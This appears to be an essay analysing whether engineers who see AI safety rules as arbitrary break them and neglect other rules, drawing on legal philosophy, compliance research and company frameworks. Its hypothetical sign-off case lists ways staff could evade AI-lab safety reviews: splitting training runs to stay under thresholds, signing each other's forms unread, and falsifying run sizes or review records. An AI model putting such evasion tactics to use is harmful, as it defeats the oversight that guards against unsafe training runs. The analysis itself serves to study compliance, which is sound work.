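# How perceived arbitrariness in AI safety rules affects compliance by engineers

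## What makes a safety rule seem arbitrary

Companies that build advanced AI, and armed forces that use it, try to keep the work safe with rules. For example, a model must pass certain tests before release, only certain people may handle its files, and commanders must keep human judgement in decisions to use force. An organisation's safety framework is the whole set of these rules, thresholds, reviews and reporting duties. Much of it depends on engineers and soldiers who carry out the steps unsupervised. One worry is that if they come to see a rule as arbitrary, they will break it and then take the rest of the framework less seriously.

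That argument joins three separate claims:

- (a) People who see a rule as arbitrary break that rule more often.
- (b) Their view of the rule, or the sight of others breaking it, leads people to neglect other rules as well. The term for this is spillover.
- (c) The neglect makes the system less safe.

Each claim needs its own evidence. If researchers find that technicians skip a checklist they think is pointless, that supports (a) but not (b), because the same technicians may follow every other rule carefully. Proof that they neglect other rules too would still not establish (c), because some of those rules may never have prevented anything. The uncertainty also compounds. Someone who gives (a) a 70 percent chance, (b) a 70 percent chance if (a) is true, and (c) a 70 percent chance if both are true should give all three together about a 34 percent chance.

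### The rules that engineers and soldiers work under

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety framework as a developer's plan for assessing and reducing the risks of its AI systems. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine of them contained capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and the company must add protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards,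 and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them.

These policies began as promises, and the Preparedness Framework remains voluntary, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), though the EU AI Act now obliges leading developers to have such a policy. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR excerpts, goes further by requiring large developers to write and publish a framework and comply with it. An engineer who skips a step in the framework may therefore put the company in breach of the law as well as its own policy.

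Few engineers ever decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most deal day to day with limits on access and test environments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, lists approval by several people before anyone can access unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and sandboxes (sealed computing environments) that restrict outgoing connections by default. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, added further reviews. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026),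 a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

Military users of AI work under a looser requirement. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Applying that wording takes far more case-by-case judgment than applying a 30-minute limit, which takes almost none.

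### Kinds of perceived arbitrariness

Perceived arbitrariness is the belief, held by someone who must follow a rule, that the rule lacks a good reason, does not fit the case, or applies to people inconsistently. The belief may be false. It can arise in several ways, which need different remedies.

A safety rule can seem arbitrary when nobody has told engineers the reason for it, even if the reason is excellent. Buhl and colleagues propose safety cases, which would help. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. On their account, it must show that the company followed its framework and also justify the framework, including the choice of thresholds. An engineer who could read one would at least know what the thresholds were for.

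A rule can also seem arbitrary when it has a good, known reason that doesn't apply to the engineer's current work. For example, a rule against connecting test models to the internet is meant to stop a model from attacking outside systems. An engineer testing a tiny model that can barely complete a sentence will wonder what the rule is protecting.

Thresholds can also seem arbitrary because they could have been set elsewhere. OpenAI's governance framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a severe harm, and nobody could show that 50 is right and 45 wrong. Legal thresholds are open to the same complaint. As passed, the EU AI Act presumed that a model carried systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, while California's act set its threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10^26. Companies also change their thresholds.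 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated ones for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An engineer who sees a threshold change may conclude that the company has learned something, or that the old threshold had become inconvenient.

An engineer can agree with a rule's purpose and with where it sets the limit, and still object that managers enforce it on one team but not another. Vague requirements probably draw this complaint more than precise ones, because two managers can interpret "appropriate" differently in good faith.

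Finally, a rule may seem arbitrary to people who had no say in it. OpenAI's governance framework lists who may propose updates to it: the Safety Advisory Group, five heads of function such as the chief information security officer and the general counsel, and executive leadership. Engineers who run the training jobs are not on the list, though they can take an idea to someone who is. Having a voice and being treated even-handedly are central to the theory of procedural justice, which concerns how fairly people think rules are made and applied.

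A rule can be burdensome without seeming arbitrary. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) being monitored. An engineer can resent that burden and still think the rules wise. Researchers studying compliance can easily confuse the two complaints, because people who dislike a rule for being slow may well tell an interviewer that it is pointless. If burden alone drives rule-breaking, a faster procedure will reduce it far more than a better explanation of the rule.

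A rule with a sound reason may seem arbitrary to someone who never heard the reason. People may also respect an arbitrary number that a manager copied from an old draft, because they all assume that an expert worked it out.

### Why a sound rule gives wrong answers

Better drafting cannot make a rule fit every case. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation with a justification behind it. For example, the justification for barring anyone under sixteen from driving might be that only responsible people should drive. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults onto it.

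In Schauer's sense, a generalisation is a rule only if people treat it as a reason to act even in the cases it gets wrong. He calls such a generalisation "entrenched". If people set it aside whenever it gives the wrong answer, they are treating it as a tip. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* draws the same distinction between a "serious" rule, which cuts off further thought about what to do, and a rule of thumb, which is only information or advice.

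Schauer argues that entrenchment can be worthwhile despite the silly results it guarantees, because people who are free to depart from a rule whenever it looks silly will sometimes make "a silly calculation of silliness". He compares procedures over many decisions. If strict rule-following produces six mistakes in a thousand and free judgement produces ten, the rule is the better procedure, even though each of the six will look like evidence against it. The full comparison multiplies the frequency of mistakes by their harm.

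Schauer derives from this what he calls the asymmetry of authority. A person who has weighed everything, including the value of having rules, may correctly conclude that she should break a rule today. She then has reason to break it, but the person who designs the procedure still has reason to stop her, because the designer must choose one arrangement for everybody and many of those who reach her conclusion will be wrong. Larry Alexander (1991) makes the point more starkly in *The Gap*, a reply to Schauer, writing that a rule may allow no exception where a person ought to break it "and yet be an ideal rule for all that."

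Attempts to close this gap have met objections. Alexander points out that a rule with an exception for every justified breach would amount to "follow this unless the reasons for following it are outweighed", which is worth almost nothing as a rule. Punishing every breach, including those that turned out well, might deter people, but Schauer doubts that most societies would be willing to do it. He suggests punishing only breaches that prove wrong, but very severely. Alexander replies that too many people would break the rule in the mistaken belief that they were right, and that harsh punishment for honest error is hard to accept.

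Some engineers who say that a safety rule makes no sense in their case will be right, and the rule may still be a good one. How far they should follow it anyway depends on whether the people who write rules are better placed to judge than the people who follow them. Alexander openly assumes that they are, because they have more expertise or work in calmer conditions. In AI development, that assumption can be wrong. The rule-writer may have more time and less stake in a launch date, but the engineer often knows more about the model, and a rule written for last year's systems may rest on facts that are no longer true. Schauer says that whether rules are good to have depends on the setting.

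### A hypothetical case: the second sign-off

A hypothetical company requires a second sign-off, by an engineer from another team, for every training run above 10^24 operations. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

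Suppose the company starts 200 runs of this size a year and each review takes a working day. If reviews were optional, the engineers would skip 150 of them as pointless. Only one of those 150 would have caught a mistake, a faulty setting that gives the model a path to the internet. Requiring them all therefore takes 150 days of work to catch one mistake, which is worthwhile if the mistake would have done more harm than losing that time. Yet 149 of the 150 engineers would be right that their own review achieved nothing. The engineer who is wrong would feel just as sure, and nobody can identify that engineer beforehand.

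This one rule can produce each kind of perceived arbitrariness. The sign-off might appear without explanation as a compulsory field in the job-launching software. An engineer might need a new sign-off to restart a run with the same code and data after a hardware fault. Her run might be 2 percent above the threshold, while a colleague's, 2 percent below, starts at once. She might learn that the team behind the company's main product got a waiver in the week before a launch, or that a committee set the threshold without asking anyone who trains models. If she thinks the review is worthwhile but hates losing the day, she finds the rule burdensome, not arbitrary.

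The engineer may then comply, doing what the rule requires for whatever reason, perhaps only because the software blocks unsigned jobs. Or she may defer, following the rule willingly even when nobody is watching. The company's records look identical in both cases, but the difference would show if the block failed over a weekend. An engineer who merely complies would start her run, while one who defers would wait until Monday for the second signature. A safety framework for fast-changing technology needs deference more than its records can show, because the software will not block every dangerous step an engineer could take.

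The engineer may also ask for an exemption for restarted runs. That is the most useful response for the company, because the people who wrote the rule learn where it doesn't work as intended. But asking takes time, and she is unlikely to bother if she has seen waivers go to favoured teams.

An engineer may also work around the required step. To stay under a rule's threshold, she could train the model in two halves, starting the second from the saved result of the first. She and a friend on another team could agree to sign each other's forms without reading them, which satisfies the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose. If nothing goes wrong, the practice may spread until it no longer feels like a violation, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

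Finally, she may file a false report, either by entering a smaller figure for the size of the run or by recording a review that never took place. An auditor can find a missing review, but a false entry hides it, so the company sees full compliance with a rule that nobody follows and has no reason to fix it. Counts of recorded violations are therefore a poor test of claim (a), and they may be least reliable where engineers respect the rule least.

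### Rules that seem too weak

The same engineer might also think the sign-off illogical because a short run that teaches an already powerful model to find security holes could use far fewer than 10^24 operations and need no second signature. Schauer calls this under-inclusion, and people who work on AI safety often complain of it. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their first frameworks in 2023, OpenAI planned new tests at every doubling of effective compute, a measure of training scale, and Anthropic at every fourfold increase. A commentary, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, cited research in which one ability, learning from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase. Risk could therefore conceivably change over a threefold increase or less, which made Anthropic's wider spacing potentially unsafe. Another commentary, *On OpenAI’s Preparedness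 Framework*, objected that the decision procedure did not require all four of the groups involved to sign off before OpenAI deployed a risky model or continued development past a checkpoint.

Critics of this sort have little reason to break the rule they object to, because they can meet it and then do more than it requires. Claim (a) therefore hardly applies to them, but claim (b) still might. An engineer who decides that the thresholds are there for show may also stop believing in the reviews and reporting duties, without breaking any rule.

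## Why one bad rule might weaken the others, and why it might not

An engineer who decides that a threshold is only for show has no reason yet to doubt her duty to report a suspicious test result, which may have a different author and a much better reason behind it. Her view of one rule will change how she treats another only if something connects the two. Social scientists have proposed several connections, each of which implies a different remedy. There are also respectable arguments that people keep the rules separate in their minds, and one argument that pointless rules help a group keep its important ones.

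### Losing faith in the rule-makers

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obey largely because they think an authority is legitimate, meaning that it has a right to their obedience, and less because they fear punishment. From surveys of the public, he concluded that legitimacy depends mainly on procedural justice, which for him included respectful treatment by officials, a chance to be heard, and even-handedness.

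Claim (b) is that an authority that loses legitimacy weakens all of its rules at once, because legitimacy belongs to the authority. If managers give the product team a waiver that they refused to an engineer's own team, she has less reason to follow their rules on handling model weights, even though those rules have not changed.

For claim (a), Tyler's theory predicts less damage from bad rules than it first appears to, because people who think an authority is legitimate will follow rules they disagree with. A foolish rule should therefore do little damage if managers consulted people about it and apply it evenly. Enforcing a rule only on unpopular teams should do a lot of damage, even if the rule is wise.

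Paul Robinson, a scholar of criminal law, and the psychologist John Darley put more weight on what the law requires. They argued in the 1990s that criminal law has moral credibility when it punishes the people the community thinks deserve it, and that it loses some of that credibility each time it visibly departs from this. Janice Nadler later tested the idea in experiments. Robinson and Darley argued that credibility matters most where people can't tell for themselves whether an act is wrong. For example, many people rely on the law to know what counts as insider trading, but not to know that murder is wrong.

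Many AI safety rules are more like the law against insider trading than the law against murder. An engineer may be unable to see for herself why a particular log must stay switched on, so she has to take somebody's word for it. If Robinson and Darley are right, compliance with those rules would suffer first. But their theory is about injustice, and a pointless sign-off usually just wastes time. Applying the theory here requires the further assumption that rule-makers lose credibility by looking foolish in the same way as by looking unjust. That seems plausible, since either one gives the engineer less reason to take their word.

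Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan studied American regulators and the businesses they inspected. In *Going by the Book* (1982) they called a requirement unreasonable if, at a particular site, it would not bring the intended benefit or would cost far more than the benefit was worth. Businesses whose inspectors insisted on such requirements tended to become resentful, do the minimum, contest citations and stop volunteering information. On this account, spillover reduces cooperation that nobody can compel. At an AI company, that would include an engineer mentioning that something about last night's run looked odd, which the company can't check the way it can check a form for two signatures.

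Bardach and Kagan wanted inspectors to use discretion and overlook violations that didn't matter. Under Tyler's theory, that is risky because an exception that seems sensible to one team can look like favouritism to another. A company could reduce this risk by publishing its exceptions and the reasons for them, so that anyone in the same position can claim one.

### Running out of patience

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) offered an explanation that, unlike the theories so far, doesn't depend on what people think of the rule-makers. It drew on interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies, and found that each employee's decision depended on the burdens and benefits they expected. People comply up to a point, then comply less. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with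 126 employees, identified a perceived conflict between security and productive work as a reason for not complying.

If employees have a limited willingness to follow rules, a pointless rule uses up some of what the others need. A sensible employee might drop the pointless rule and keep following the rest, which would leave the other rules unaffected. If she can't drop it, she may neglect a useful rule instead. Suppose the job-launching software won't start a run without a pointless second sign-off, while nobody checks whether she reads the previous night's monitoring logs. She may get the sign-off and leave the logs unread. A company that automates enforcement of its least useful rules could therefore weaken compliance with the others, even if no one lost respect for them.

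The budget theory also predicts that burden matters more than arbitrariness. A pointless rule that takes one click should do almost no harm, while a well-justified rule that takes a week should do a great deal. The moral credibility theory implies roughly the opposite. Researchers could test the two theories against each other by varying a rule's burden and its apparent purpose independently.

Psychological reactance is a different kind of impatience. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who lose a freedom, or fear losing it, feel driven to restore it. In an early experiment, participants rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they could not choose it as a gift. The obvious way to restore a freedom is to break the rule that took it away, as claim (a) requires. If that is impossible, a person might assert herself elsewhere, as claim (b) requires. But people can also react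 this way to a sound rule, so a finding that they resist restrictions doesn't show that they are responding to arbitrariness.

Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, looked for this kind of spillover. In June 2020 they asked 993 people in Germany to imagine that vaccination against COVID-19 was either compulsory or voluntary. Average reactance, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.44 under the compulsory policy and 2.54 under the voluntary one. For each extra point of reactance, the intention to get a flu jab, which remained voluntary, was 0.20 points lower on another seven-point scale. In an American follow-up with 579 people, those who felt more reactance to a mandate also had slightly weaker intentions to wear masks and keep their distance from others.

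This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned the policy, but not how angry people were about it. People who are angry about one compulsory vaccine probably have doubts about vaccines generally, and would have been less keen on the flu jab anyway. In the German results, at average levels of support for mandates, the mandate lowered flu-jab intentions by about 0.19 points through reactance and raised them by about 0.20 through everything else. The second figure could easily be chance, but together they give no sign that the mandate reduced flu-jab intentions on average. All the scenarios were also hypothetical.

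The averages combine opposite results for supporters and opponents of mandates. People who already supported mandates felt more reactance towards the *voluntary* policy, so for them the estimated spillover was positive. Among opponents it was negative, and explaining the benefits of high vaccination rates shrank it from 0.85 points to 0.70. If engineers are similar, a new rule would reduce compliance with other rules mostly among those who disliked it from the start, and a good explanation would help only modestly.

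### Rule-breakers who cannot report each other

Spillover can also occur when nobody's attitude changes. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) presents a mathematical model in which people choose how far to go in some behaviour, such as tax evasion, and are then paired at random. The law caps the behaviour. The government catches some breaches itself but otherwise relies on partners to report them. Only partners who are within the law will report, because an investigation would expose their own conduct too.

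Suppose, as a simplified example, that managers notice 10 percent of safety breaches themselves, and that one colleague sees each of the others and reports it only if her own record is clean. If 90 percent of staff have clean records, the chance of detecting a breach is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90, or 91 percent. If the company then introduces a rule so strict that 60 percent of staff break it, only 40 percent can safely report anything, and the chance of detection falls to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 46 percent. This applies to every kind of breach, including those that everyone agrees are serious.

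Acemoglu and Jackson analyse a version with two laws and find that an excessively tight law on one behaviour can make the law on another completely ineffective. They suggest that criminalising small-scale drug offences may do this to laws against theft and gangs. With a loose law on the first behaviour, however, people break the second law less than they would with no law on the first, because obeying the loose law gives them the option of reporting a partner. The model is therefore an argument against rules that most people will break, not against having many rules.

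In an AI company, the engineer who split her training run in two to stay under the threshold would hesitate to report a colleague who had disabled a monitor, since investigators might look at her runs next. The company could fix that by promising not to punish minor breaches revealed by a report. The same promise would do little to persuade an engineer to report if she had stopped believing in the framework.

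### Judging rules one at a time

A driver who thinks a speed limit is absurd will usually still stop at a red light, because she can see what the light is for. Engineers may treat their rules the same way. An engineer who keeps model weights off her laptop because she worries about theft still has that reason even if other rules make her fill out forms she thinks are silly. On this view, claim (a) is true and claim (b) is mostly false.

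Green tape theory, from the public administration scholar Leisha DeHart-Davis, fits this picture, because it explains obedience by the qualities of each rule. Green tape is her name for effective rules, as opposed to red tape. DeHart-Davis, in *Green Tape and Public Employee Rule Abidance*, gives such rules five attributes and expects each of them to increase compliance:

- written form;
- logic, meaning a valid connection between what the rule requires and what it is for;
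- consistent application;
- optimal control, meaning that the rule restricts people enough to work and no more;
- a purpose that the people affected understand.

The UNC School of Government's *Green Tape in Organizations* describes a research project that included interviews with more than 200 local government employees and surveys of over 2,000.

Engineers see a rule as arbitrary mainly when it lacks logic, consistency or an understood purpose. The unexplained sign-off has no understood purpose, requiring another one to restart an identical run is illogical, and the product team's waiver is inconsistent. Optimal control has more to do with burden, although a rule that controls far more than it needs to will also seem illogical. Written form is less closely related to arbitrariness, because an unwritten rule can make perfect sense, but different managers will probably remember it differently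 and so apply it inconsistently.

None of the five attributes covers whether people had a say in making the rule. Having a say is central to procedural justice, and *Formalization and consistency heighten organizational rule following* (Borry et al., 2018) lists whether a rule is "democratically derived" alongside DeHart-Davis's attributes as another way in which rules differ. A rule could therefore have all five attributes of green tape and still seem arbitrary to engineers who learned of it on the day it took effect.

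People can judge a rule on its own merits only if they can see what it is for. Engineers can do this for many security rules, but will find it harder for a capability threshold based on biology they never studied. One bad rule should therefore reduce compliance with the rules that engineers follow on trust, but not with those whose purpose is obvious.

### Getting used to it

People may also talk themselves into accepting a rule. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) notes that psychologists had good evidence for two contradictory findings, that people resist restrictions and that they persuade themselves restrictions are fine. It proposes that people's response depends on whether the restriction is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent.

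In one study, 76 students were told that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some then read that the lower limits would definitely come into effect, some read that this depended on a vote that would probably pass, and others read nothing about legislation. Compared with the last group, the first group viewed lower limits more favourably and the second less favourably, though the second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both effects came from people who drove often. A second study, with 258 Americans, used a ban on phoning while driving and found the same pattern when the ban would apply in the United States, but not when it would apply in India.

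Those are small samples, and the researchers measured opinions, not driving. Later studies of real policies had similar results. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies in which people rationalised a change more once it had taken effect, including one of San Franciscans facing a ban on plastic water bottles. The Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) describes seven studies by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm of measures including smoking bans, seatbelt laws and speed limits. Reactance was much stronger before a measure came in than afterwards. The researchers attribute this to people first concentrating on what they personally will lose, then paying more attention to the benefits for society once the rule is in place.

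If engineers respond like this, anger about a new rule poorly predicts how they will treat it a year later, and a survey in the week of the announcement would exaggerate both (a) and (b). But AI safety rules are rarely absolute. Companies grant waivers and revise thresholds, and Laurin and colleagues count a restriction as non-absolute if it exempts some people, is hard to enforce or might be repealed. Their experiments varied only the certainty that a law would pass, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that waivers have the same effect. This possibility is a second reason, besides fairness, to be careful with waivers.

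Rationalisation has a cost too. Engineers who have made their peace with a useless rule will stop asking anyone to repeal it.

### Pointless rules as practice

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argued that pointless rules can strengthen important ones. They call a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. One of their examples comes from the Awá, a people of Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, though on nine hunting trips in one season they used only nine of the 402 they carried. By custom, the feathers must be dark, and the others mock the one man who uses bright ones.

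People who want to know whether their group still enforces its important rules may have to wait a long time for someone to break one. Silly rules give them more chances to see whether anyone objects to a violation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated groups of 100 artificial agents. Some agents always punished violations, and the rest never did. An agent gained a point if a bystander enforced an important rule on its behalf and lost a point if not, so staying in the group was worthwhile only if more than half the members were punishers. Agents could leave at any time, and punishers lost a small fraction of a point in every interaction to signal that they were punishers.

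The results depended on that cost and on what the agents already believed. When agents correctly and confidently believed that 60 percent of members were punishers, they learned nothing from silly rules, and groups with many silly rules were more likely to shrink and collapse. The researchers then made the agents less confident without changing the true figure. When the cost of signalling was low, about three quarters of the groups in which 90 percent of interactions concerned silly rules survived 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Among groups with fewer silly rules, even those that survived lost most of their members before stabilising. When the share of punishers fell to 40 percent, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was the right response because membership was no longer worthwhile.

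In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied artificial agents that could learn. The agents earned points by eating berries in a simple video-game world. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 time steps, so agents couldn't easily tell which berry had hurt them. In some runs, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent, and others earned points by zapping the marked agent. In other runs, eating a certain harmless berry also marked an agent.

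In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), agents never learned to avoid poisonous berries when there was no taboo. They ate fewer with a taboo on the poisonous berries, and fewer still when a second, silly taboo was added. The second taboo raised the group's total score, which includes the points lost through punishment, only in the middle of training. The paper attributes the benefit to extra practice at enforcement, which carries over to the rule that matters because spotting and punishing a violator takes much the same skill whatever the rule. Complying, by contrast, requires learning what each rule forbids.

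This may apply to engineers to some extent. A reviewer who regularly sends back incomplete forms may find it easier to stop a dangerous run, and an engineer who sees colleagues take even small rules seriously learns that they would probably object to a large breach. But the simulated agents could not become cynical. In the berry game, the two taboos looked identical to an agent that hadn't worked out which berry was poisonous, so no agent could perceive one of them as arbitrary. The agents in the 2018 model knew which rules were silly, but they were uncertain only about enforcement, not about the people who wrote the rules.

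When colleagues insist on a pointless sign-off, an engineer learns that her company enforces its rules, but also that it writes bad ones. If they all ignore the sign-off, she learns that the company writes bad rules and doesn't enforce them, so a pointless rule that goes unenforced is the worst kind to have.

The 2018 model also treats silly interactions as additional, so they never displace important ones. The compliance budget is based on the assumption that they do, which is closer to the truth in a company where a review takes a working day.

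### A numerical illustration

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how a few pointless rules could lead a reasonable person to break a rule she has never examined. The calculation uses the method of updating beliefs that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave their agents, but applies it to the quality of rules instead of the number of punishers.

Suppose we represent an engineer's belief about the proportion of sound rules in the framework with a Beta(9, 1) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. This is equivalent to her having seen nine sound rules and one pointless one. Her estimated probability that the next rule is sound is the first number divided by the sum of the two, or 9/10. Each pointless rule she meets adds one to the second number.

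In this example, an engineer rates the harm a sound rule prevents at 10 and the burden of following any rule, sound or pointless, at 8. A pointless rule prevents no harm. She follows a rule she hasn't examined if she thinks the probability that it is sound is above 0.80, because 10 times that probability then exceeds 8.

| Pointless rules she has met | Belief | Estimate that the next rule is sound | Follows an unexamined rule? |
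|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | Yes |
| 1 | Beta(9, 2) | 0.82 | Yes |
| 2 | Beta(9, 3) | 0.75 | No |
| 3 | Beta(9, 4) | 0.69 | No |

After three pointless rules, the engineer reasonably breaks rules she knows nothing about, because her experience suggests that following them isn't worth the effort. Trust also takes longer to rebuild than to lose. She would need to encounter eight sound rules in a row before her estimate rose above 0.80 again.

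The result depends on the starting numbers. An engineer with ten times as much experience, and so a Beta(90, 10) belief, also starts at 0.90 but falls only to 0.87 after three pointless rules, and keeps complying. The burden of following a rule matters even more. If it were 2 instead of 8, the first engineer would comply with any estimate above 0.20, and three pointless rules would change nothing. Spillover therefore threatens burdensome rules that barely seem worth following, while easy rules against great harms are fairly safe.

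The spillover also requires her to think that the rules have a common source. Suppose a safety committee wrote the three pointless rules, while the rules on model weights come from a security team that she trusts and regards as entirely separate. She learns nothing about the security team from the committee's failures, so her estimate for its rules stays at 0.90 and she follows them. If she suspects that the two groups work in the same way, the estimate falls to between 0.69 and 0.90. It drops below 0.80 once she thinks this is about 48 percent likely. A company that publishes all its rules as a single framework may encourage that suspicion.

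Real engineers will also miscount the pointless rules. Schauer's point about good rules that give wrong answers applies here, because a review that finds nothing wrong doesn't prove that the rule requiring it is pointless. An engineer who treats three uneventful reviews as three pointless rules will lose faith in a framework that is working as intended. Sound rules are harder to count because engineers can't see the accidents those rules prevented.

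### Telling the theories apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, but they differ enough for evidence to count against some and not others.

| Theory | Claim (a): the disputed rule | Claim (b): other rules | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (Tyler) | People break it more if the process was unfair; a fair process protects even a foolish rule | They neglect other rules from the same authority | Rules from a separate, trusted authority suffer just as much |
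| Moral credibility (Robinson and Darley) | People break rules that offend their sense of justice | They defer less where they can't judge for themselves | Deference on unfamiliar rules survives repeated injustice |
| Unreasonable regulation (Bardach and Kagan) | People do the minimum and contest the rule | They stop volunteering information | Voluntary reporting holds up when officials rigidly enforce pointless rules |
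| Compliance budget (Beautement and colleagues) | People skip rules that cost them more than they gain | Burdensome rules crowd out those that nobody checks | A pointless rule that takes seconds does as much damage as one that takes days |
| Reactance (Brehm) | People resist losing a freedom, even for a good reason | They assert their freedom elsewhere | Provoking anger about one rule leaves behaviour under others unchanged |
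| Lost reporting (Acemoglu and Jackson) | More people break a rule that is too tight | Breaches of other rules go unreported, and so increase | People who are breaking one rche rule report other breaches as often as anyone else |
| Separate judgement | People break rules whose point they can't see | Little or no change | People neglect rules they still believe are sound |
| Rationalisation (Laurin and colleagues) | People come to accept a rule that is certain and permanent | Little change once the rule has settled in | Resentment of a fixed rule grows after it takes effect |
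| Silly rules (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | People follow a cheap pointless rule if others enforce it | Enforcement of important rules improves | Human groups with more pointless rules enforce important ones no better |

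## Experiments on arbitrary and unjust rules

Researchers can test some of these theories by randomly assigning some people a pointless or unfair rule and others a better one, then comparing how they behave. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in behavior probably comes from the rules and not from differences between the people. Surveys and accident reports can't rule out that second explanation. However, most participants in these experiments are students or online workers with a few dollars at stake, and few of them know more about the rule's subject than the person who wrote it.

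### Obeying a rule that has no purpose

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) removed every ordinary reason for obeying a rule to see who would obey it anyway. Most of their 14,034 participants were Americans who do small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

In the basic task, a participant moves a circle across a screen. She starts with 20 units of money, worth $1 in total, and loses one unit every second until the circle crosses a finishing line. Her first click sends the circle to a red traffic light, where it stops. A second click, which she can make at any time, sends it on. She learns from the instructions that she will earn the most by moving as fast as possible, but that the rule is to wait for the green light, which takes 12 seconds to appear. Waiting costs her about half of what she could have earned. Nobody punishes her for going early, nobody else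 gains or loses by it, and the researchers don't know who she is.

Seventy percent of participants waited. When the researchers first checked that people understood how much money they would lose by waiting, 58 percent waited. Sixty percent obeyed an abstract version of the rule, which was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, so habits learned on real roads can't be the main explanation. Other researchers, some using quite different tasks, have mostly found rates between 50 and 65 percent. Nobody was watching, so these people were deferring to the rule and not merely complying under pressure.

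To find out why, Gächter and colleagues asked further participants what they would do if various proportions of other people obeyed the rule, or disapproved of breaking it. About 22 percent would follow the rule whatever others did or thought, and roughly three in ten would always break it. For many of the rest, the decision depended on other people. On average, 29 percent would obey if hardly anyone else did, compared with 56 percent if almost everyone did. People who had only read about the task also expected most participants to wait, and 90 percent of them believed that most people would consider jumping the light at least somewhat inappropriate. Even a rule with no purpose can therefore lead people to expect that others will follow it, which gives them a reason to follow it too.

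Seeing others break the rule reduced compliance more than seeing them obey increased it. In another experiment, participants repeated the task while watching the recorded movements of up to six earlier players. When they saw no other players, 77 percent waited. One rule-breaker in a group of two or more lowered that share by about 8 percentage points, and when all six players broke the rule, it fell to 55 percent. Seeing everyone obey made no clear difference. Seeing rule-breakers also had a small effect on what participants did later, when they were alone again.

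The researchers then added reasons to obey. In a new baseline group, 55 percent waited. When jumping the light cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, 61 percent waited. Adding a 10 percent chance of losing all the money from the task had almost no effect, but a 90 percent chance raised the share who waited to 78 percent.

Most people obeyed the traffic-light rule even though there was no reason for it. This counts against the simplest form of claim (a), that people break a rule when they can see no reason for it. A more careful version is that people break a rule *more often* if it seems arbitrary. The donation comes closest to testing that version, because it gave the rule a purpose. It raised obedience by about 7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points in either direction. A purpose therefore probably helps, but in these experiments it mattered less than near-certain punishment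 or the conduct of other people.

An engineer's situation differs in ways that could make her less obedient. Waiting at the light is pointless, but it costs participants only money, and none of them had the expertise to conclude that the rule was a mistake. An engineer may believe that a required test gives misleading results, and that she knows this better than the person who required it. She may also face the same rule every week for years. One group in the experiment did the task alone three times, and among those who had answered questions about the cost, obedience went from 50 percent to 63 and then 59. This doesn't suggest that repetition made them less obedient, but three rounds take only a minute or so.

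### Rules from opponents and from an AI

Participants might also have assumed that the researchers had a hidden reason for the arbitrary rule, in which case they didn't perceive it as arbitrary. *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society* (Suri, Gächter and colleagues, 2026) made that assumption harder to hold by telling some participants that another online worker had chosen the rule.

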